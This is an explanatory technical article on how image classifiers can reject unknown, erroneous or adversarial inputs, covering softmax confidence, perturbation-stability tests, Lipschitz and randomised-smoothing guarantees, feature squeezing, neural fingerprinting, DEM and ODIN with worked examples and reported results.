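# Perturbation stability and k-nearest-neighbour distance as tests for rejecting unknown and fake inputs

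## Why a classifier needs to be able to reject an input

Perturbation stability and k-nearest-neighbour distance are two tests for deciding when a classifier should reject an input. A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might assign a handwritten digit to one of the numerals 0 to 9, or a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. Rejecting an input means withholding the classifier's answer and passing the case to a person or a fallback procedure. An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, even one that belongs to none of its classes.

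*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) measured how confident a classifier is about inputs that belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so it could only answer with one of the ten digits. They then gave it printed letters in various typefaces. The probability it gave its chosen digit averaged 92% for the letters and 91% for images of random noise. Both averages were higher than the 86% for real digits that the network got wrong.

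### Why the output layer always picks a class

The last layer of such a network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The highest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The probabilities always sum to 1, so a classifier with ten classes must give at least one of them 10% or more. It has no eleventh output for "none of these".

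Ideally, an input unlike anything in the training data would give ten equal probabilities, but Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* that this does not happen. One reason is that the exponential in the softmax formula turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. If nine of the ten logits are equal and the tenth is higher by 2, the softmax confidence is 45%. A lead of 4 gives 86%, and a lead of 6 gives 98%. Training on digits does nothing to keep the logits close to equal when the input is a letter.

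Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits, because only the differences between them affect the result. In a classifier with three classes, logits of 12, 8 and 7 give the same probabilities as logits of 3, −1 and −2, with a confidence of about 98% in the top class. The logit margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logit, is 4 in both cases. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that scores which keep the overall size, such as the highest raw logit, tended to do best at picking out unfamiliar images. They attribute this to the network's internal activations, which were larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

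Under softmax, a high probability for one class forces the others down, which can inflate confidence on inputs that belong to no class. One remedy is to give each class an independent yes-or-no output, so that all of them can be low at once. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of methods on images of plant disease, replaced the softmax layer with five such outputs.

### Errors, unknown inputs and fakes

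A classifier may need to reject an input for quite different reasons. *A Survey on Learning to Reject* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) divides rejection into failure rejection, unknown rejection and fake rejection.

A failure is a known input that the classifier gets wrong. An input is known, or in-distribution, if it comes from the same source as the training data. Even good classifiers make such errors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) puts the best accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, at close to 91%.

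An unknown input, also called out-of-distribution or OOD, comes from a different source than the training data, often from a class the model never saw. Ferreira and colleagues describe a vision system trained on street scenes with no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, any class the system picks is wrong. Researchers call an unknown input near-OOD if it resembles the training data and far-OOD if it does not. For a classifier of dog breeds, a wolf would be near-OOD and a page of print would be far-OOD.

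Fake inputs are made or altered to pass as genuine. Some are adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gives a wrong answer, usually with high confidence. Others are AI-generated content presented as real. The classifier may label these correctly, for example by labelling a generated photograph of a cat as "cat", but an insurer or a newspaper would still want to reject the photograph.

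These categories do not reliably match how dangerous an input is. A photograph of a foggy street may count as unknown to a system trained in clear weather, yet the system may label everything in it correctly. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that a rejection test should be judged by how well it catches wrong answers, whatever kind of input produced them. That standard is sensible for a car, which may brake needlessly if an input is needlessly rejected, but it does not help with the generated cat. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) makes the related criticism that current evaluations mostly treat known and unknown inputs separately, although a deployed system receives them mixed together.

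### Scores, thresholds and measures

Every test in this field reduces an input to a single number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. In Roady and colleagues' rule for a classifier with $K$ classes, an input $x$ gets the classifier's top class if its score $S(x)$ is at least the threshold $\delta$, and otherwise gets class $K+1$, which stands for rejection. With a threshold of 0.80, an input scoring 0.93 gets the top class, while one scoring 0.71 is rejected and goes to a person.

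The score may come from the output layer, as softmax confidence does, or from an inner layer. An inner layer represents each input as a vector of numbers called an embedding. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose one photograph has the embedding (0.2, 1.5, 0.9) and another has (0.3, 1.4, 1.0). The straight-line distance between them is 0.17, so the network represents them as nearly alike. A third photograph at (2.0, 0.1, 0.1) is 2.4 away from the first.

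Accuracy is a poor measure of a rejection test. If one input in a hundred is unknown, a test that accepts every input is 99% accurate even though it catches none of the unknown ones. Researchers therefore mostly report two other figures.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. Suppose four known inputs score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unknown inputs score 0.92 and 0.50. The known input scores higher in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

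FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that a test accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. If the threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 known photographs and 570 of 1,000 unknown ones, FPR95 is 57%.

### Softmax confidence as the baseline

Softmax confidence requires no extra computation, and Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as the baseline for detecting both errors and unknown inputs. Its absolute value is misleading, as the 92% for letters shows, but a threshold depends only on how inputs rank, and genuine digits usually receive even higher confidence. On the digit network, softmax confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97, and digits from letters with an AUROC of 0.85.

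Softmax confidence is worse at detecting unknown inputs when they resemble the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles. Its softmax confidence distinguished the newspaper's text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80. For weblogs, which are closer to newspaper prose, the AUROC was 0.61, and the network's average confidence on them was 93%.

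*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and describes their baseline as still hard to beat five years later. Newer scores beat it on many unknown inputs, but not on all. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for a range of scores on five collections of unknown images. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 for five of those scores on SSB-hard (unseen classes close to the known ones) and Textures (surface patterns), along with the average over all five collections.

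| Score | What it uses | SSB-hard | Textures | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | highest class probability | 0.72 / 74% | 0.82 / 61% | 0.82 / 57% |
| Maximum logit | highest raw class score | 0.73 / 76% | 0.88 / 46% | 0.84 / 50% |
| Mahalanobis distance | distance from the embedding to the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the data | 0.49 / 92% | 0.90 / 43% | 0.67 / 72% |
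| ViM | embedding and logits together | 0.66 / 80% | 0.98 / 11% | 0.84 / 43% |
| ReAct | logits, after capping unusually large activations | 0.73 / 78% | 0.93 / 30% | 0.87 / 42% |

ViM accepts only 11% of the textures, which is a very good result, but it accepts 80% of SSB-hard, more than the 74% that softmax confidence accepts. Mahalanobis distance does slightly worse than guessing on SSB-hard. A claim that a score "beats the baseline" therefore means little unless we know which unknown inputs the score was tested on.

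The baseline has held up even better at detecting the classifier's own errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that none of the prevalent methods outperformed it across a range of realistic sources of failure. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that no advanced score consistently outperformed it across the medical datasets tested.

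Methods that are better at detecting unknown inputs are often worse at detecting the classifier's errors. *VOLTA* (2026) describes this trade-off for many of the methods that improve on softmax confidence, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that techniques tuned for unknown inputs generally do less well at catching errors. The clearest example is in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which tested scores on 56 image classifiers. One score, GRAM, uses correlations among a network's inner activations. It separated known from unknown images with an AUROC of about 0.90, whether or not the classifier had labelled the known images correctly. At telling correct labels from incorrect ones, GRAM scored 0.50, no better than chance, so a system relying on it alone would accept the classifier's ordinary mistakes as readily as its correct answers.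 Softmax confidence, by contrast, was highly sensitive to whether the label was correct.

That sensitivity is also its weakness, because a model's uncertainty can be low on an unknown input. *Learning and the Unknown* makes this point in general terms. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. Uncertainty was very low for some of the clothing and high for some of the digits, so no uncertainty threshold could completely separate the two groups.

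*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) extends the objection to scores based on embeddings. Such a score measures whether an input has an unusual representation inside the network, not whether it came from a different source. When an input has one of these properties but not the other, the score makes errors that no threshold can remove. The objection also applies to k-nearest-neighbour distance whenever the embedding comes from a classifier trained only on known inputs.

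### From ambiguous characters to distant ones

The reject option began with machines for reading printed characters. C. K. Chow set it out in a 1957 paper, "An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions", and developed it in 1970 in "On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff". Chow proved that, for a given rate of rejection, a machine makes the fewest errors if it rejects every character whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. If a correct answer carries no penalty, a rejection a penalty of 1 and an error a penalty of 10, the threshold is 90%. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are available and that every input is one of the listed characters. An ink blot breaks the second assumption. Suppose the only possible characters are 3 and 8, which are equally common, and the chance of seeing such a blot is one in a billion if the character is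 a 3 and one in a trillion if it is an 8. The 3 then has a probability of 99.9%, so the machine accepts the blot as a 3. In 1993, Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson added a separate rule that rejects an input when its probability density, summed over all the classes, is too low. They called this distance rejection, to distinguish it from Chow's ambiguity rejection. The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* makes the same distinction but calls the two kinds ambiguity and novelty rejection.

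A perturbation test makes small changes to an input, runs the altered copies through the classifier, and computes a stability score that is higher the less the output changes. It rejects the input if the score is too low, on the reasoning that a well-founded decision should not change when the input's content stays the same.

A k-nearest-neighbour test measures how far an input lies from its k-th nearest training point, usually by comparing embeddings, and rejects the input if that distance is too large. The test does not use the class probabilities, so it can reject an input even when the classifier is highly confident.

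## Why a correct decision should survive small changes to the input

A perturbation test assumes that a small change to an input leaves the right answer unchanged. For example, a slightly brighter copy of a cat photograph still shows a cat, so the right label is still "cat". A classifier that chose "cat" because of the animal's shape should choose it again for the copy. If it labels the copy "dog" instead, at least one of its two answers is wrong, and brightness affected a decision it should not have.

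A changed label does not show which of the two answers is wrong, and the original may well have been right. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied mild changes to small photographs from CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes. JPEG compression changed 22% of the labels, although the four networks they tested had mislabelled only about 14% of the originals. At least a third of the labels that changed must therefore have been correct originally. A changed label is a reason for doubt, but rejecting an input for that reason will sometimes discard a correct answer.

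### When a small change alters the right answer

The argument assumes that the change preserves the true label. This assumption fails for inputs near a real boundary between classes. For example, if the top of a handwritten 4 is almost closed, lengthening one stroke by a pixel may turn it into a 9, and a good classifier should then change its answer. A perturbation test would penalize the classifier for changing its answer, even though both answers were right.

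Which changes are harmless also depends on the task. A slight blur does not matter for telling a cat from a truck, but it could erase the small deposits that distinguish one eye disease from another. For tabular data, it is often unclear which changes are harmless.

Kalita and Singh checked the premise by asking a vision-language model to name the class of 360 perturbed photographs and 60 unaltered ones without seeing the original labels. The model gave the original class for all 420. The check covered three sets of ordinary photographs but not the study's retinal scans, and no human raters repeated it. It therefore supports the premise mainly for ordinary photographs, where there was least reason to doubt it.

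### Distance from the decision boundary

An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in 3,072-dimensional space. A classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where the two highest logits are equal. A perturbation moves the point, and the label changes only if the point ends up in another region. A decision therefore survives all small perturbations unless the point is close to a boundary, in which case a small move across the boundary changes the label.

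Instability can also expose adversarial examples, because an attacker usually starts from an input that the classifier labels correctly and changes it as little as possible. If the change has length 0.5, the original input lies 0.5 away on the other side of a decision boundary, so the altered input is at most 0.5 from that boundary.

### How far the logits must move

The logits put a limit on when a label can flip. Let $a$ be the class with the highest logit $z_a$, and let $m$ be the logit margin. A perturbation changes each logit $z_j$ by some amount $d_j$. The label can flip to another class $b$ only if the new logit of $b$ at least equals the new logit of $a$:

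$$z_b + d_b \ge z_a + d_a, \quad\text{so}\quad d_b - d_a \ge z_a - z_b \ge m$$

The last step holds because $m$ is the gap to the runner-up, and no other class is closer than that. The two changes must therefore add up to at least $m$, so $|d_a| + |d_b| \ge m$. The square of $|d_a| - |d_b|$ cannot be negative, which gives a limit on the same sum:

$$|d_a| + |d_b| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d_a^2 + d_b^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert d \rVert$$

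Here $\lVert d \rVert$ is the length of the whole vector of logit changes, which includes the changes to all the other classes. Putting the two together, a flip requires

$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert d \rVert$$

Suppose the logits are 5, 2 and 1. The margin is 3, so the logits must move by at least $3/\sqrt{2}$, or 2.12, before the label can flip. The smallest such change lowers the top logit by 1.5 and raises the runner-up by 1.5, which leaves them tied at 3.5. If only the top logit moves, it has to fall by 3. For the third class to win, the logits must move by at least 2.83, because that class starts 4 behind. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) uses the same even split between the top two logits to show that the constant $\sqrt{2}$ cannot be improved.

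The decision can stay the same even when the logits move by more than 2.12. For example, adding 2 to all three logits moves them a Euclidean distance of 3.46 but leaves their order unchanged.

The inequality also limits what a perturbation test can add to softmax confidence. The margin can be computed without perturbing the input, and an input with a small margin usually has low confidence already. The only new information from perturbing it is how the logits move, which added little on ordinary, unaltered images in Kalita and Singh's experiments.

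### Guarantees that cover every small change

Checking the inequality directly means running each perturbed copy through the network to see how far the logits moved. A Lipschitz constant makes this unnecessary. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its logits never move more than $L$ times as far as its input does. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ then moves the logits by at most $L\varepsilon$, so it cannot flip the label if

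$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves this guarantee. With a margin of 3, it covers every perturbation shorter than 2.12 if $L$ is 1, but only those shorter than 0.021 if $L$ is 100. Checking it takes a single run of the network, and it holds even for the most harmful perturbation within that range.

A useful value of $L$ is hard to find. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid value, but usually one so large that the guarantee covers only tiny changes to the input. Alternatively, each layer can be built so that its constant is at most 1. The paper compares the two kinds of network on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must be at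 least 100. The network with a constant of 1 was guaranteed to keep its decision within a distance of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. A large margin is therefore evidence of stability only if $L$ is known.

The guarantee also fails if the value used for $L$ is too low. Brau and colleagues warn that one common method of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an estimate that is too low and a guaranteed distance that is too large. Standard transformer attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

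In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the inequality to reject adversarial examples. If an attacker can move an input by at most $\varepsilon$, a successful attack must end at a point where the margin is at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. Rejecting every input with a margin that small catches every such attack, however the attacker found it, but also rejects genuine inputs with small margins. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues estimated $L$ near each input because no useful overall value was available. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, one version of their test rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Training the network on adversarial examples, which tends to enlarge its margins, cut this to 32.2%, and the test still caught at least 99% of attacks.

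Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee and works with any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs each copy through the classifier and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority label stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

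$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that a noisy copy gets the most common and second most common label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 90% and 10%, $R$ is 0.64. In practice the probabilities have to come from a finite number of copies, so the procedure abstains when the leading label is not clearly ahead. On ImageNet, with a 0.1% limit on the chance of returning a label other than the true majority, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most abstentions at 100 copies thus came from too little sampling, not from a lasting tie between labels. The 0.1% concerns the random draw of the noise and is not the chance that the label is wrong.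 Computing a guaranteed distance took far more copies than choosing a label: 110 seconds per ImageNet image, against 0.15 seconds for a label from 100 copies.

### Stable but wrong

A correct decision should be stable, but stability doesn't show that a decision is correct. An input can lie in the wrong region, far from any boundary, so that small changes leave the wrong label in place. This may happen when a dog crosses the road in front of a vision system with no class for dogs, since nothing in the system's training required a boundary near such an input. Brau and colleagues point out that a guarantee for a confidently wrong prediction ensures only that the model stays confidently wrong for nearby inputs.

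Stability can still be worth measuring for its own sake. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) give the example of an insurer whose model turns down an applicant. If the applicant challenges the decision, the insurer may want to show that slightly different details would have led to the same result. This would rule out a small measurement error as the reason for the refusal, but the refusal could still be wrong.

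Kalita and Singh found many stable errors on OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans with four classes (two eye diseases, deposits called drusen, and normal eyes). They tested seven networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs, retraining only the last layer on the scans. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 66%, but the networks kept their original label 91% to 94% of the time across six mild changes, including blur, noise and a two-degree rotation. ResNet-18, one of the seven, was wrong on 37% of the scans, but only 8.7% of its labels changed under perturbation. Even if every changed label had been a wrong one, the network would still have kept its wrong labels more than three-quarters of the time.

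The rotation slightly inflates these stability figures. The scans are only 28 pixels wide, and in this experiment rotating them by two degrees changed no pixels. Without the rotation, stability falls to between 90% and 92%, still far above the accuracy.

A shift in class frequencies is part of the explanation. In the training data, 47% of the scans were normal and 8% showed drusen, while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. The networks had learned to favour the common classes. ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen, and its wrong answers for the other drusen scans were as stable as any of its answers.

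Kalita and Singh corrected for the shift by adding to each logit the logarithm of the ratio of the class's frequency in the test set to its frequency in the training set. This raised the logit for drusen by 1.14 and lowered the logit for normal eyes by 0.64, so the network now ranked drusen above normal for any scan where normal had led by less than 1.78. Across 33 runs, including some with fully retrained networks, the share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%. The gap between accuracy and consistency, a score that combines unchanged labels with steady confidence, shrank about 40%, from 0.264 to 0.162. This correction used the true class frequencies of the test set. When they estimated the frequencies without labels, as a deployed system would have to, the gap shrank by only 15%.

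The researchers also suspected that networks trained on everyday photographs were poorly suited to retinal scans, but a ResNet-18 trained only on the scans still had a gap of 0.206. In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, they removed 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its labels for them stayed the same under 82% of the changes. Correcting the class frequencies removed about four-fifths of the gap added by removing the images. Uneven training data can therefore produce stable errors on its own, but more than half of the gap on the retinal scans remains unexplained.

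### Random and worst-case perturbations

A random perturbation, such as camera noise, has no particular direction relative to the decision boundary. A worst-case perturbation is the one of a given size that does the most harm, and an attacker searches for it. Scher and Trügler argue that the shortest distance to the boundary is a poor measure of how an input will fare under random noise, because such noise may almost never move the input in that direction. For the same reason, testing with random noise gives only weak evidence that a decision would withstand an attack.

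Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how weak it is for a flat boundary. Suppose the boundary is at distance $\varepsilon$ from an input with $n$ dimensions, and the test picks a random point within a larger distance $\delta$ of the input. The chance that the point lies across the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

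If $\delta$ is twice $\varepsilon$, this limit is 37.5% in two dimensions but about one in 3.5 million in 100 dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, it is about one in $10^{192}$. A random step spreads over all of these dimensions, so typically only about 1/55 of its length points towards or away from the boundary. An attacker can point the whole step towards the boundary.

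Sutton and colleagues tested this on real networks. For each image, they searched for a small adversarial perturbation that changed the label. When they found one, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. The table gives the share of test images for which the search succeeded and, of those, the share that the network mislabelled under at least one random perturbation.

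| Images | Dimensions | Adversarial change found | Random, up to 2 times as long | Random, up to 5 times | Random, up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 3% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

Random testing missed more than 99% of the vulnerable images when its perturbations were twice as long as the adversarial one. When they were ten times as long, it found far more of these images than the formula for a flat boundary predicts, except on Fashion-MNIST, whose images have the fewest dimensions. This may be because real boundaries curve, or because the search missed the shortest path across the boundary. Even so, 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long as the adversarial one missed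 97.5% of the vulnerable ImageNet images.

More samples reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. If 1,000 random perturbations all leave the label unchanged, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such perturbations would change it, but an attacker needs only one that does.

Random noise can help identify adversarial inputs. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measured how much Gaussian noise an image could take before fewer than 70% of its noisy copies kept its label. On MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial examples tolerated significantly less noise than natural images did, partly because they often lie close to the decision boundary. If an adversarial example lies just across a flat boundary, even weak noise moves nearly half of its copies back across, so fewer than 70% keep its label. By design, the measure ignores rare directions in which a small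 change would alter the label, so a natural image can score well and still be easy to attack.

Randomised smoothing obtains a worst-case guarantee from random samples by replacing the classifier with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input. Moving the input slightly can change the vote shares only slightly, whatever the network does at any single point. The guarantee therefore applies only to the vote, and the original network may still have adversarial examples within the guaranteed distance.

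## How a perturbation test is run and what it detects

A perturbation test expresses the stability of a decision as a number, in five steps:

1. Choose several changes that should not alter the right answer, such as a slight blur or a small rotation.
2. Run the classifier on the original input and record its label, its class probabilities and, in some versions of the test, its embedding.
3. Apply each change to a fresh copy of the original and run the classifier on every copy.
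4. Compute a stability score from the differences between the outputs for the original and for the copies.
5. Accept the classifier's label if the score reaches the threshold, and otherwise reject the input.

Designers usually set the threshold so that 95% of known inputs pass. A test with six changes runs the classifier seven times per decision, compared with once for softmax confidence.

Kalita and Singh used six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint Gaussian noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. How much a change altered the pixel values was a poor guide to how many labels it changed. On CIFAR-10, brightening altered the pixel values about twice as much as JPEG compression did, but it changed only 3% of the labels, while compression changed 22%. On the retinal scans, compression changed only 2% of the labels, while noise changed 22%. A designer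 therefore has to try each change on the actual network and data. When Kalita and Singh raised the strength of all six changes in steps, the test became worse at finding errors, with its AUROC falling from 0.90 at the mildest setting to 0.76 at the strongest.

### Labels, confidence and embeddings

The simplest stability score is the share of copies that keep the original label. It is coarse, because six copies allow only seven possible values and many inputs tie at the top. Another measure is the average change in softmax confidence. Kalita and Singh combine the two into a consistency score:

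$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

Here $S$ is the share of copies that keep the label and $D$ is the average size of the change in confidence. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" with a confidence of 0.90. Five of the six copies stay "cat", with confidences of 0.88, 0.91, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.90, and the sixth becomes "dog" with 0.70. Then $S$ is 0.83, $D$ is 0.05 and $C$ is 0.89. The formula is flawed because $D$ compares the highest probability on each copy, whichever class it belongs to. A switch from "cat" at 0.90 to "dog" at 0.90 therefore adds nothing to $D$, although it lowers $S$.

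A test can also measure how far the embedding moves, which may reveal a disturbance inside the network even when the label stays the same. *AEGIS* (2026), a detector of adversarial images for vision sensors, combines several measures. It records whether mirroring the image changes the label, how many copies disagree with the majority label, how closely each copy's inner-layer features match their average, and how widely the class probabilities are spread. Mirroring is suitable for a picture of a cat but not for a road sign with an arrow, because it reverses the arrow's direction.

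### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing perturbs an input in ways that tend to undo an attack. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reasoned in *Feature Squeezing* that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker room for harmful changes. If the class probabilities change sharply after a squeezer removes some of that detail, the input is probably adversarial.

One squeezer reduces the number of shades. To keep $i$ bits per colour value, it multiplies each value (from 0 to 1) by $2^i - 1$, rounds to a whole number and divides by $2^i - 1$. With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white. If an attacker has darkened a white stroke from 1 to 0.7, rounding restores it to 1. Another squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated altered pixels.

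The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, for whichever squeezer $s$ makes that sum largest:

$$\max_s \sum_k \left| p_k(x) - p_k(s(x)) \right|$$

The score ranges from 0 to 2, and the test rejects inputs with high scores. Taking the maximum across squeezers helps because different squeezers undo different attacks. On MNIST, reducing the digits to black and white detected at least 98% of the attacks that spread small changes over many pixels. It detected only 56% of the attacks from one method that changes a few pixels drastically, while median smoothing detected at least 89% of that method's attacks.

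Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only genuine images, aiming to reject no more than 5% of them. The best combination of squeezers caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the test caught at least 98% of the examples made by the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search at length for a very small change, but only 21% of those made by the fast gradient sign method, which shifts all the pixels in a single step. Each of these rates for individual attacks comes from only about 50 attacked images, but Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, also found that detection rates varied widely when they compared detectors on a range of attacks.

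Photographs are much harder to test this way than digits. On MNIST the threshold was 0.003, because squeezing hardly affects a genuine digit. On CIFAR-10 it had to be 1.14 to keep false alarms near 5%, so the test ignores changes in the class probabilities that would far exceed the threshold for a digit.

### Neural fingerprinting

Neural fingerprinting trains the network to change its output in a prescribed way when a genuine input is perturbed, whereas most perturbation tests rely on the output staying the same. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting*, Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues (2018) chose small secret perturbations $\Delta x_1, \dots, \Delta x_N$ and, for each class $j$, the response $\Delta y_{i,j}$ that each perturbation should produce. In their digit network, every perturbation was meant to raise the output for the correct class by 0.7 and lower each of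 the others by 0.235. They used an extra penalty during training to make the network produce these responses on genuine images.

To test an input, the method applies all the perturbations and measures how far the responses are from those prescribed for each class:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \varphi(x + \Delta x_i) - \varphi(x) - \Delta y_{i,j} \right\rVert$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the vector of logits, scaled to length 1. The method accepts the input if $D_j$ is below the threshold for at least one class. The trained responses generalized to genuine images the network had not seen, but mostly not to adversarial ones.

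Against attackers who knew the network but not the fingerprints, the AUROC was at least 0.98 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of 20 ImageNet classes. Dathathri and colleagues searched for the number and size of perturbations that gave the best results, which inflates these figures. However, 32 randomly chosen sets of fingerprints on CIFAR-10 also averaged 0.98 or more against each attack. Training with fingerprints did not reduce the network's accuracy. The main practical drawback is that adding fingerprints to a finished classifier requires retraining it.

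### DEM

Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) designed DEM (DNN Enable Monitor) for aircraft systems, where a person could examine the few outputs it flags. DEM needs no access to the network's internals. It draws 1,000 random points around the input, changing each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, and counts how many keep the original label. If the count is above a threshold, DEM certifies the output. The count tends to be lower for adversarial examples, which often lie close to a decision boundary.

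Some classes are less stable than others, so DEM uses a separate radius $\varepsilon$ and threshold for each predicted class. Katz and colleagues tried every combination on a set of genuine and attacked images and kept the one with the best weighted success rate. Catching attacks counted for 70% of that rate and accepting genuine images for 30%.

On two CIFAR-10 networks, DEM caught between 86% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the class. It accepted more than 90% of genuine frog images but wrongly rejected about half of the genuine cat images. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their overall results do not meet aerospace certification standards. They excluded every image that the networks misclassified without an attack, and they calibrated and tested DEM with the same type of attack. Their trial therefore does not measure how well DEM finds ordinary errors or other kinds of adversarial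 example.

A second version of DEM uses two thresholds. It accepts an input with a high count, marks one with a low count as adversarial, and sends anything in between to a person.

### ODIN

ODIN also perturbs the input, but it is not a stability test. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, designed it to detect unknown images. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence in its chosen class:

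$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ shows how each pixel affects the logarithm of the softmax confidence $p_{\max}$. A small step raises that logarithm by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for known images than for unknown ones with the same confidence, so the step raises confidence more on known images.

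Suppose a known and an unknown image both have a confidence of 0.80, with gradient sums of 100 and 25. A perturbation with $\varepsilon$ at 0.0012 raises the confidence of the known image to about 0.90 and that of the unknown one to about 0.82, so a threshold between the two values now separates them. ODIN treats a large response to the perturbation as a sign that an input is known, whereas a stability test treats it as a reason to doubt the input.

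ODIN also divides the logits by a large number, the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 1,000, the score effectively ranks inputs by how far the highest logit is above the average of the others. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, this scaling generally improves the separation more than the perturbation does.

ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped ImageNet photographs as the unknown images. It helped much less with near-OOD images. Liang and colleagues trained the same type of network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs, and used images from the other 20 as the unknowns. In that test, ODIN reduced FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

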